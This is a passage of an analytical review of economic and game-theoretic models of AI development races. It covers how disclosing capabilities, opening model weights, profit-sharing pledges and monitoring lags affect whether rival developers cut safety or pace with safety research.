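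A state far behind may give up for the same reason that protected the leader's margin in the simpler model. Suppose the runner-up knows that it is 0.6 behind, and *e* is 0.5. To beat a fully safe leader, it would have to cut its safety below 0.4, so winning would be worth less than 0.4 to it, while a safe win by the leader is worth 0.5. It does better to let the leader win, so the leader can be fully safe. A weak state that knows only its own capability has no such reason to stop. It cuts its safety in the hope that its rival is weak too, and where luck matters it sometimes wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another analysis of risky technology races between states, similarly concludes that a laggard with little capability will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

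Whether the runner-up gives up depends on enmity as well as on how far behind it is. At *e* = 1, it would stop competing only if the lead were at least 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite North Korea as a weak state whose enmity was high enough for it to pursue nuclear weapons anyway.

They illustrate the model with four historical cases.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | American and Soviet long-range missiles: high risk |
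| **Capabilities public** | The space race: high risk | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. The launch of Sputnik that same October, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and President Eisenhower responded by speeding up an American programme that he had not treated as urgent.

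The cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since the researchers chose them and sorted them into categories afterwards. In the missile case, the country that believed it was behind was soon ahead. Its arsenal grew, but it is not clear that the chance of an accident during development did. The researchers say that the space race was probably less dangerous than many others. But the missile case does show that rivals can respond to false claims about capability, which strengthens the argument for inspectors.

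Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to measure, so they look for signs that developers were confident about how effort would turn into results. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily to finish sooner and went ahead with the Trinity test, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing capabilities would be safest early on and most dangerous near the end, when governments would most want to know them.

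In an extension of the model, the losing state may also test unsafely. If both states' safety counts equally, neither gets the full benefit of its own caution, and both are less careful. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and enmity is 0.9, each chooses 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety mattered (unless it would have been fully safe anyway). The extension probably describes AI better than a race in which only the winner is dangerous, because several developers test and deploy powerful models at the same time.

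Neither model lets developers use what they learn to make an agreement or to punish a rival that speeds up. Both assume that developers either have information or lack it from the outset. They therefore capture the temptation that disclosure creates, but not how it might help enforcement. Studying that requires models in which developers respond to one another over time.

### Openness about what?

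Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treats openness as several separate choices with different effects.

He is most worried about sharing source code and scientific results promptly. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the frontier and the leader will have a smaller lead. He gives the example of a safety mechanism that a developer can only build once the rest of the system works, and that takes six months to design and test. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first. One with a month's lead must choose between skipping the work and letting a less careful rival overtake it. The same applies to a safety method that makes the system slower. Among many developers with similar capabilities, he argues, at least one will probably go ahead without the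 safeguards.

In the race model, this amounts to a fall in the lead, *D*. Bostrom also describes how developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even when someone else builds it first. This lowers enmity, *e*. The leader's safety depends on the ratio of *D* to *e*. If openness cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader keeps its safety at 0.4 only if enmity also falls, from 0.5 to 0.25.

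A developer could be open now, while the stakes are low, and closed later. Because it can reverse this policy, the policy isn't a credible promise to share and so doesn't lower enmity. Bostrom does see the policy's appeal, since results published years before the critical stage will have spread by then anyway.

According to Bostrom, sharing data raises similar issues to sharing code, as well as privacy problems. But many data sets are useful for one application and do little to advance AI research, so sharing them should narrow the lead less than sharing code would.

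He thinks openness about safety methods is unambiguously good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may contribute more to safety than to capability, because developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Safety is also a public good, so it is more likely to attract people with no stake in the race. Limiting what else is revealed matters a great deal, because a detailed account of how a developer controls its model may also explain how to build a better one.

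He thinks openness about capabilities helps governments and the public to prepare, but he cites the model by Armstrong and colleagues as a reason to expect it to make the race more dangerous. The model's formulas give more mixed results, since public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when µ was 1 and *e* was 0.5. The benefits he describes also come largely from informing people other than competitors, so a rule requiring confidential reports to a regulator could keep most of these benefits.

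Finally, he favours openness about goals and governance, because rivals that expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to undercut each other. He suggests that rivals support this openness by holding shares in one another's companies, setting up joint research ventures and having a trusted third party monitor progress. Such openness comes closest to disclosing decision rules, which helps programs to cooperate.

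Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative. The argument about code depends on how much of a leader's advantage comes from code. A developer that leads because it has far more computing power keeps most of its lead after publishing its methods, but an open-weight release gives rivals the trained model that the computing power produced.

### Whether open models shrink the prize

*How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* tentatively suggests that open models, if anything, slow the race, though many people assume they speed it up. The essay starts from a simple market in which identical customers value a model according to how much its developer spent on training. If a free model is worth $7 a day to a customer and a closed one is worth $10, the closed model's developer can charge at most $3 a day. If free models keep improving, some companies will decide that training a better one isn't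 worth the cost.

That argument is more persuasive about whether to enter the race than about how hard to compete in it. If the developer improves its closed model until it is worth $12, it can charge $2 more, just as it could without a free competitor. A company already in the market therefore has the same reason to improve as before. Comments on the essay add that if a developer cares most about being slightly ahead of the best open model, a better open model gives it a reason to train a better closed one.

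Lower profits don't necessarily make anyone safer, either. In the race model, enmity (*e*) depends on the value of losing relative to the value of winning, with both measured relative to a disaster. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing to a safe rival 5 and a disaster 0, so that *e* is 0.5. If free models reduce the value of winning to 8 and of losing to 4, *e* is still 0.5 and the leader is no more careful. But if they reduce the value of winning to 8 and raise the value of losing to 6, because the loser can build on free tools, *e* falls to 0.25. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

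*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* makes a related argument about states. If a rival can easily steal the winner's weights, winning is worth less and losing is less bad, so better security gives both sides more reason to race. Publishing the winner's weights would also narrow the difference between winning and losing, but open models from companies further behind don't give the loser access to the winner's system. A government that wants a military advantage cares less about lost revenue than a company does.

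Developers could also share profits instead of the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 race model a pledge by each firm to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Suppose firms pledge half of such profits and regard the donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Enmity of 0.5 then falls to an effective 0.31, and a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.64 instead of 0.4. The pledge gives rivals no technology, so it reduces enmity without shrinking the lead.

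Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely abandon the pledge after learning each other's capabilities, and that a pledge is most attractive when the race is most dangerous. In their model, disclosure is compatible with restraint if firms have already agreed to share the gains. The pledge would be hard to enforce, however, because the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to hold it to its promise.

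## Theory: whether rivals slow down when each can see the other's progress

In the race models, each developer picks a safety level once and cannot change it, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. Real developers can watch each other and change course. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask when firms that can see each other's progress would stop without any agreement.

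### Stopping where a rival can see it

In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

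For example, suppose that progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 0.4 per period and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.2. Let the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, start at 0.1 per period and double every 3.5 periods. A firm whose rival has already stopped continues until the hazard matches its own gain of 0.4, after about 7 periods.

If both firms are still advancing at period 7 and A stops, B sees this and is in the position of a firm advancing alone, so it stops too. A therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping, and it prefers to do so because the hazard now outweighs what it could gain even if B stood still. B reasons the same way, so neither firm goes further. Fudenberg and Koh prove that there is a date of this kind by which the race ends in every equilibrium. The proof requires that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and that both firms are rational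 and know this about each other.

The cap comes later than the firms would like. When they advance together, each firm's profit grows by only 0.2 per period, because each loses from the other's progress. Both would therefore do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 0.2, after 3.5 periods. The chance that disaster has struck is 40 per cent by then and 78 per cent by the cap. The firms can't coordinate on the earlier stop, because if one stopped after 3.5 periods, its rival would continue to 7.

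### Late news and limited trust

When a firm stops and its rival doesn't yet know, the firm's profit shrinks as the rival advances, and it is still exposed to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh study this with a random delay before each firm learns that the other has stopped. They use a gain of 0.5, a loss of 0.25, a discount rate of 0.1 and a constant hazard of 1, so disaster would come after one period on average.

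With these values, racing forever is an equilibrium if news takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average, since neither firm gains by stopping first. There are also equilibria in which both stop. With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would still rather stop second, so both may keep racing for a while. The gain from waiting shrinks as news arrives faster.

This becomes more complicated if each firm suspects that the other may never be willing to stop. Trust here means the probability each firm assigns to the other being willing. The firms can both stop at an agreed moment without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it hears the news. For each method, a formula gives the trust required.

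| Average delay of news (periods) | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Faster news makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it makes it harder for both firms to stop together, because a firm loses less by breaking the arrangement and racing on until it hears that its rival has stopped. If news takes 2 periods to arrive, a firm that does this gets 5.5 times its current profit instead of 10 times if the rival has stopped, and 1.2 times instead of 0.7 times if the rival never stops. If news takes half a period, the firm gets 8.1 times its current profit by waiting for proof when the rival has stopped, so it needs much more trust in its rival before it will stop without that proof.

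Two firms whose trust in each other is 8.3 per cent can stop together if the detection delay is 4 periods. If a disclosure rule cuts the delay to 2 periods, or to 1, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and an endless race is no longer certain. If trust is below 4.7 per cent, even instant detection doesn't help. These trust levels are so low because the assumed hazard is extreme enough to make almost any chance of ending the race worth taking. The pattern matters more than the percentages. A modest improvement in detection can do harm when trust is neither very low nor high.

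These results also depend on firms being unable to resume once they stop. If firms can resume, a rival's threat to start again can sustain a race beyond the cap or support an earlier stop than the cap allows. AI developers can resume at any time, so a different model is needed to describe their race.

### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the most advanced model is within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point there is a hazard, and pausing removes it only once safety research catches up. Firms that "pace" advance at speed *g*, level with safety research.

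Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, β the rate at which profit falls with its rival's progress, and *r* the discount rate. The example below uses α = 0.4, β = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, with a constant hazard *h* beyond the safety threshold. In the first case, each firm picks one speed forever and never learns what the other is doing. If both start at the threshold, a firm's expected profits, as a multiple of its current profit per period, are as follows.

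| Hazard | Race while the other paces | Both pace | Both race | Pace while the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

At a hazard of 0.05, both firms are better off racing than pacing. At 0.15 the payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and at 0.25 a Stag Hunt. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), Katzke and Futerman, as well as Young, hold that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a Stag Hunt, because a race brings the threat of war and of losing control of AI. In this model they are right if the hazard is above 0.20. Between 0.10 and 0.20, pacing requires some way for the firms to respond to each other.

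Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sustain pacing when each sees the other's capability immediately, depending on two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra profit growth the firms get if both race, and equals 0.10 here. Below it, pacing from a tie cannot last. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the extra growth a firm gets from racing if its rival's speed stays the same, and equals 0.20 here. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing remains an equilibrium but racing at all times does not.

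A firm that is ahead has to give up its lead for pacing to begin. It slows down while the follower races to catch up, and then both keep to the speed of safety research. The leader's gain depends on what the follower does next. In one example, with different values, a leader that slows down gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if the follower never stops racing, against 0.3448 if the leader had raced on. If the follower paces after catching up, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety.

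### The critical lag

Developers often use models internally for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag *L* between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. The capability earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed, so *L* is also the detection lag. For a constant hazard, their Proposition 4 has three cases.

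- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), no equilibrium sustains pacing, however short the lag.
- If *h* is between the two cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only if *L* is no longer than a critical lag *L\**.
- If *h* is at or above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag.

Racing is an equilibrium in all three cases. A firm that slows down alone from a tie loses profit and makes nobody safer, because the rival's model is then the most advanced. When the hazard rises with distance from the safety threshold, the cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

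In the middle case, the threat of a permanent race keeps firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as everything it sees is consistent with its rival pacing, and otherwise races forever. A firm that starts racing has *L* periods before its rival can respond, and it keeps the lead of *L*(1 − *g*) that it builds in that time.

The critical lag is the lag at which breaking away and pacing are worth the same. Finding it in the example takes four steps.

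1. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 5.
2. Before the rival notices, a racing firm's profit grows by 0.4 from its own progress and falls by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from its rival's. Discounting takes off the remaining 0.3, so only the hazard reduces the value of later profits. This stage is worth (1 − exp(−*hL*))/*h*.
3. Afterwards both race, and discounted profit changes at a rate of 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, with the hazard on top. The firm reaches this stage with probability exp(−*hL*), so it is worth exp(−*hL*)/(*h* + 0.1).
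4. Setting the sum of the two stages equal to 5 and rearranging gives exp(−*hL\**) = (1 − 5*h*)(1 + 10*h*), so *L\** is minus the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by *h*.

| Hazard *h* | (1 − 5*h*)(1 + 10*h*) | Critical lag *L\** (periods) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 × 2.0 = 1 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.45 × 2.1 = 0.945 | 0.51 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 | 3.13 |
| 0.19 | 0.05 × 2.9 = 0.145 | 10.2 |
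| 0.20 | 0 × 3.0 = 0 | unlimited |

At a hazard of 0.20, a firm that raced forever without its rival ever responding would get 1/0.20 = 5, the same as from pacing, so it gains nothing by breaking away. If a period is a year, firms facing a hazard of 0.11 can pace only if each learns of the other's internal progress within about six months. At a hazard of 0.15, each can take more than three years to learn of it.

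Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest placing an outside evaluator inside each company, such as METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models. Some developers have promised to admit such evaluators. For the theory to apply, the findings have to reach rivals, because an evaluator that reports only to its host company does not shorten the lag before rivals learn of that company's progress. The evaluator needs to reveal how fast development is going, but not how the model works.

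Such a disclosure rule would matter only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. Below 0.10, firms race even if they see each other's progress immediately, and above 0.20 they can pace without seeing it at all. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If *g* were 0.75 instead of 0.5, they would be 0.05 and 0.10, and firms facing a hazard of 0.11 could pace however late they saw each other's progress. Real developers can influence *g*, which firms in the model cannot, for example by publishing safety methods. In this example, that would help more than any rule about disclosing capabilities.

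Two of the model's assumptions bias its results in opposite directions. It assumes that AI models cause no disasters until their developer deploys them, which makes a long lag look safer than it is. It also assumes that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

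### More than two developers

The cap on irreversible races holds for any number of firms. A firm that stops at the cap knows that the others will see it stop and can reason the same way, down to the last firm, which prefers to stop. But this reasoning works only if every firm is willing to stop. If a developer has five rivals and gives each an independent 80 per cent chance of being willing, the chance that all five are is only 33 per cent.

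In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies how the number of competitors affects the speed of development. His model covers a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each devote a fixed share of their computing power to capability research. Finishing the takeoff earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have at stake. The model starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan treats these numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

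Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the laboratories would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. Under that rule, one more month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A laboratory racing against two others accepts the extra month only if it lowers the hazard by 0.083, about 33 times as much. This is partly because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but mostly because delay improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize.

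The risk rises with the number of competitors. If the industry's total hazard at a given level of research doesn't depend on how many laboratories there are, the risk is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. If each new laboratory adds a hazard of its own, research shares can fall as laboratories enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which run from one laboratory to five.

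In this model, one laboratory's restraint achieves little. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That looks much bleaker than the pacing equilibrium, in which a leader's slowdown can bring its rival to a permanently safe speed. The results differ because Gan's laboratories fix their research shares for the whole takeoff, so none can promise to slow down if, and only if, the others do. His results measure the strength of the temptation to race, but cannot show how far visibility would counter it.

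### Disagreement about the danger

Both models by Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms agree on the hazard. If firm A instead puts it at 0.15 and firm B at 0.05, B believes that both firms would be better off racing, and will race even if it can see that A is pacing. A knows this, so it has no reason to pace, even under a rule that reveals each firm's progress.

Disagreement on this scale is realistic. Gan collects estimates of 75 per cent for catastrophe in a takeoff with almost no safety effort, 25 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. These figures refer to different events, but they differ enough that some developers may think they are in a Stag Hunt while others think caution is a waste of money. Lowering the full-speed risk in Gan's model to 25 per cent shrinks the gap between racing and the common rule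 from 69 percentage points to 21.

Disclosing incidents and test results could bring the firms' estimates of the danger closer together, which disclosing progress does not do. Pacing becomes easier if B learns that the danger is greater than it thought, and harder if A learns that it is smaller, though racing may then be the right choice for the firms themselves.

Evidence that existing models are dangerous could also backfire. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that persists after everyone has stopped. Firms then weigh the gain from progress against how much it would add to the risk. A firm facing severe risk whatever it does has less future profit to protect, so a higher level of risk prolongs the race unless the risk is also growing fast. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

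### Disclosure that carries know-how

In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that sees its rival's progress learns how far the rival has got but not how it got there. Real disclosures often reveal both. In Gan's (2026) *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper about two countries, a follower learns from the leader. In the paper's illustrative calibration, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's research. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, and needs 12 months to catch up. The time the leader has to answer a secret advance depends on how long the follower takes to catch up.

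That time shrinks when the follower is better able to advance alone. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Disclosure that builds a rival's own research capacity could have the same effect. Such disclosure would shorten the detection lag, but also the time left to respond after detection.

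The time a follower needs to catch up also shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing. After two years the follower could reach the halted frontier in 5.7 months instead of 12. A reporting schedule that was frequent enough when developers agreed to slow down might therefore be too slow a year or two later. Gan compares the cost of the monitoring needed with what each country gains from cooperating, and finds that the agreement can last 18.9 months. At half the monitoring cost it can last 31.8 months, and at double the cost it can't start. The calculation leaves out a risk that Gan takes from Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control, which is that the transparency needed to check compliance can itself expose a country to attack.

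Complete sharing, by contrast, slows laboratories to the same pace as the common rule in the model with the commercial prize. Gan supposes that every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, so that all work from the same frontier and arrive together. Speed then no longer helps a laboratory win the prize. Each laboratory's research also moves the frontier for everyone, so it bears the full danger that its research adds.

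Gan's argument is compatible with Bostrom's argument that shared code makes a race more dangerous, because the two concern different amounts of sharing. Bostrom's applies to partial sharing, which narrows the lead but leaves something to win, so a small burst of speed can still decide the race. Complete and immediate sharing, which Gan considers, leaves nothing to win. Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this: they come late, developers keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. An open-weight release falls short in all three, since it provides a finished model and usually not the findings behind it. Open models that follow close behind the leaders are therefore nearer to Bostrom's case than to Gan's.

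### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

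Gan concludes that letting laboratories see each other's progress will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up. Audits might make laboratories put more effort into safety, but in his model the laboratories use part of the benefit to go faster. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the share used for capability research would rise from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. If they used the same share for safety but also followed a common rule on research, the risk would be 4 per cent.

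This conclusion assumes that the laboratories cannot respond to what they learn about each other. If they can respond, and the hazard is in the middle range, auditors could support restraint without any clause about speed, as long as rivals quickly learned when a company had sped up its internal development. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could share this information there, though competition law may limit what they can discuss.

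## Theory: when a developer gains by opening its model

A developer that will not tell its rivals how fast it is progressing may still release its model openly out of self-interest, as long as outsiders improve the model by more than the release helps its strongest rival.

### Opening to gain on the best rival

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) describes a race in which each developer has a position, a number that measures how advanced its technology is after its own research. Each developer then chooses whether to open its model. One that does gets bug fixes, improvements and extensions from outsiders, and a reputation that helps it recruit. Its rivals also gain, because they can study the model and build on it. A developer's payoff is its final position minus that of its best rival.

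Suppose all the models are closed. One developer would gain δ from outsiders by opening, and its release would add Δ*j* to the position *dj* of each rival *j*. It does better to open if

δ > max(*dj* + Δ*j*) − max(*dj*),

where both maxima run over its rivals. The right-hand side is how far the release raises the best rival's position, and the best rival afterwards need not be the same one as before.

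For example, let A, B and C start at 10, 9 and 6, and let each gain 1.5 by opening. A's release is worth 2 to each rival, B's is worth 1 and C's 0.5. If only C opens, it moves from 4 behind A to 3. If only B opens, it moves from 1 behind A to 0.5. If only A opens, its lead over B shrinks from 1 to 0.5. So B and C open and A stays closed. Because each release helps both rivals equally, no developer's best choice depends on what the others do, and this is the only equilibrium.

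| | A | B | C | Total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens | 10 | 9 | 6 | 25 | 1 |
| B and C open (equilibrium) | 11.5 | 11 | 8.5 | 31 | 0.5 |
| Everyone opens | 13 | 13 | 10.5 | 36.5 | 0 |

B and C open their models for competitive reasons, and this adds to a shared pool of work. A contributes nothing but still gains 1.5 from their releases, as much as it would have gained from outsiders by opening its own model. All three make more progress than if nobody had opened.

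Mladenovic and colleagues take this as a reason to expect laggards to open first, because leaders can learn little from a weaker model. But C opens because its spillover is small, not because its rank is low. If C's release were worth 2 to A, C would stay closed even in last place. Developers of closed models do pick up techniques from open ones, so a laggard's spillover isn't always small.

A developer can also open its model partway, for instance by publishing the weights but not the training data. Suppose A and B are closed, and a full release by C would give A 0.5 and B 2. C then opens two-thirds of the way. Up to that point, C's strongest rival is A, which gains little from the release. Beyond it, B overtakes A, and each further step helps B more than it helps C.

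The payoff fits the researchers' description of a "winner-takes-all" race poorly. C values moving from 4 behind to 3 behind as much as A values adding 1 to its lead, but in a winner-takes-all race C's gain would be worth little unless it came near the front. The model also holds each developer's own research fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that developers spend less on research because they must share their results or can use someone else's. It also assumes that developers choose whether to open their models during development, whereas in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), another model of open-weight release, they choose after development has finished.

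### Which firms get the most from outside help

The quantity given as 1.5 varies a great deal between firms. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) treats the decision to release a model as a choice between faster improvement and immediate revenue. A firm that opens its model gets outside improvements, which raise the profits of every product it builds on the model, while a firm that keeps its model closed can sell access to it straight away.

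A small firm has few products to improve, so it sells access to its model. A firm that owned nearly all the products that could use the model would have such large resources that outsiders would add little. Firms in between are the most likely to open their models. Language models are useful in so many products that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of those products, which can put them in the range where opening benefits them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said in 2023 that he did not expect Llama to bring in much revenue in the near term, but that he wanted to build generative AI into every Meta product.

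A firm whose model is much better than the best open model does better by staying closed, like A in the example, and Habibi's estimates from actual releases fit this. Such a firm may gain if the open-source community becomes less efficient, because open rivals then improve more slowly. Habibi connects this to large technology companies' calls to regulate open releases of advanced models. Those calls could also come from an honest fear of misuse, and the theory can't be used to tell the two motives apart.

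### If the law makes everyone open

A rule that forced A to open its model would raise total progress in the example from 31 to 36.5. B would catch up with A, and C would be 2.5 behind the front instead of 3. B and C would therefore support the rule and A would oppose it, regardless of its effect on anyone else.

The condition Mladenovic and colleagues give for developers' own choices to produce the most total progress is not sufficient. It is the same as the condition for an equilibrium, and the example satisfies it with total progress 5.5 below the maximum. Every release in the example adds to total progress, so the total is highest only when all developers open their models.

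More total progress is good only if it is safe. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that one unit of position is worth 0.4 of capability in that model and that enmity is 0.5. A's safety is then 0.8 if nobody opens, 0.4 if B and C open voluntarily, and 0 if everyone must open. Lower enmity could make up for the loss from voluntary release, but when A has no lead, its safety stays at 0 for any enmity above zero.

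Losing a lead may do less harm than this. In Gan's paper on two countries, when the follower keeps racing, a leader that adopts a monthly ceiling on risk and a lag on the models it uses for research lowers its own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the chance worldwide, so a leader that uses its lead to be careful alone may not make the world safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, joint restraint begins only after the leader has let its rival catch up. A compulsory tie could therefore be a starting point for restraint if the developers could watch each other and agreed that the danger was high, but without those conditions it would only be a very close race.

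Governments can also reward openness instead of requiring it, as the EU does by exempting open-source models from some duties. Mladenovic and colleagues object that such exemptions do not account for where each developer stands in the race. In the example, suppose the exemption saves a developer enough money to advance by another 0.5 if it opens its model. Most of the reward goes to developers that, like B, would have opened anyway. B rises to 11.5 and draws level with A. A now gains 2 by opening but also gives B 2, so it is indifferent, and it has lost its lead whichever it chooses.

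### Keeping a customer

Openness also affects who buys from a developer later. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a developer that sells access to its model to a company that adapts it into an application, such as a coding assistant. The developer is the only supplier in the first period, but in the second a rival offers its own model at a low fee.

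The developer chooses a fee and a level of openness, η. More openness makes the model easier to adapt, so the customer puts in more effort, attracts more use and pays more in fees. But the published tools and technical details also make the rival's model easier to adapt. What Xu and colleagues call the data flywheel discourages the customer from switching, because working with a model teaches the customer things about it that don't help with any other. If *k* is the strength of this learning and *Q* is the customer's effort in the first period, the customer stays when *kQ* is at least η.

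The table uses the values from Xu and colleagues' charts, with fees of 0.5 or 2.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Welfare is the sum of all firms' profits and users' gains.

| Learning (*k*) | Fee | Openness | Effort, period 1 | Supplier, period 2 | Welfare | Welfare with full openness required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Rival | 154 | 154 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Same developer | 56 | 154 |
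| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Same developer | 145 | 154 |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Same developer | 159 | 154 |

Openness falls and then rises as learning strengthens. When learning is weak, keeping the customer costs more than it earns, so the developer opens its model fully, charges the high fee while it can and lets the customer go. At *k* = 0.20 the customer is worth keeping, and the developer does so by publishing much less, which keeps the rival's model expensive to adapt. When learning is stronger still, the developer charges the low fee to get the customer deeply involved, and can then be fairly open.

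If the law requires full openness, the developer cannot keep the customer in any of these cases, so it charges the high fee. At *k* = 0.20 the fee was already high, and the extra openness nearly triples welfare. At 0.26 the law raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.50, but the fee rises fivefold and first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. With these values it appears only when *k* is above about 0.257, and their analysis stops at 0.267. Otherwise the law helps or does no harm. The trap can disappear if what the customer learned also helps it use the rival's model.

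The mandate also changes when the developer earns its money. At *k* = 0.26, the developer would earn 2.7 in the first period and 6.8 in the second without the mandate, but 7.8 in the first and nothing in the second with it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because a disaster would end their future profits, so a law that removed those profits could weaken restraint even while it spread technology. The model by Xu and colleagues includes no danger, so this remains a conjecture.

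The trap depends on rivals being able to use what the developer reveals. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would not necessarily help them in the same way, but Xu and colleagues do not claim that it would avoid the trap or leave society better off. They also hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so their analysis leaves out the race for capability, which matters most to restraint.

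### Where the regulator draws the line

A law that exempts "open-source" models has to say which models count. In a theoretical model by Qiu and colleagues, the regulator sets a threshold on a scale of openness from 0 to 1, and a developer below it pays a penalty representing the duties that open models escape. The developer shares revenue with a specialist firm that adapts its AI model. Openness makes adaptation cheaper, but the developer gives up part of the revenue from selling access in return for a gain in reputation. Openness also brings release costs, including the cost of managing safety risks, which grow with the quality of the AI model.

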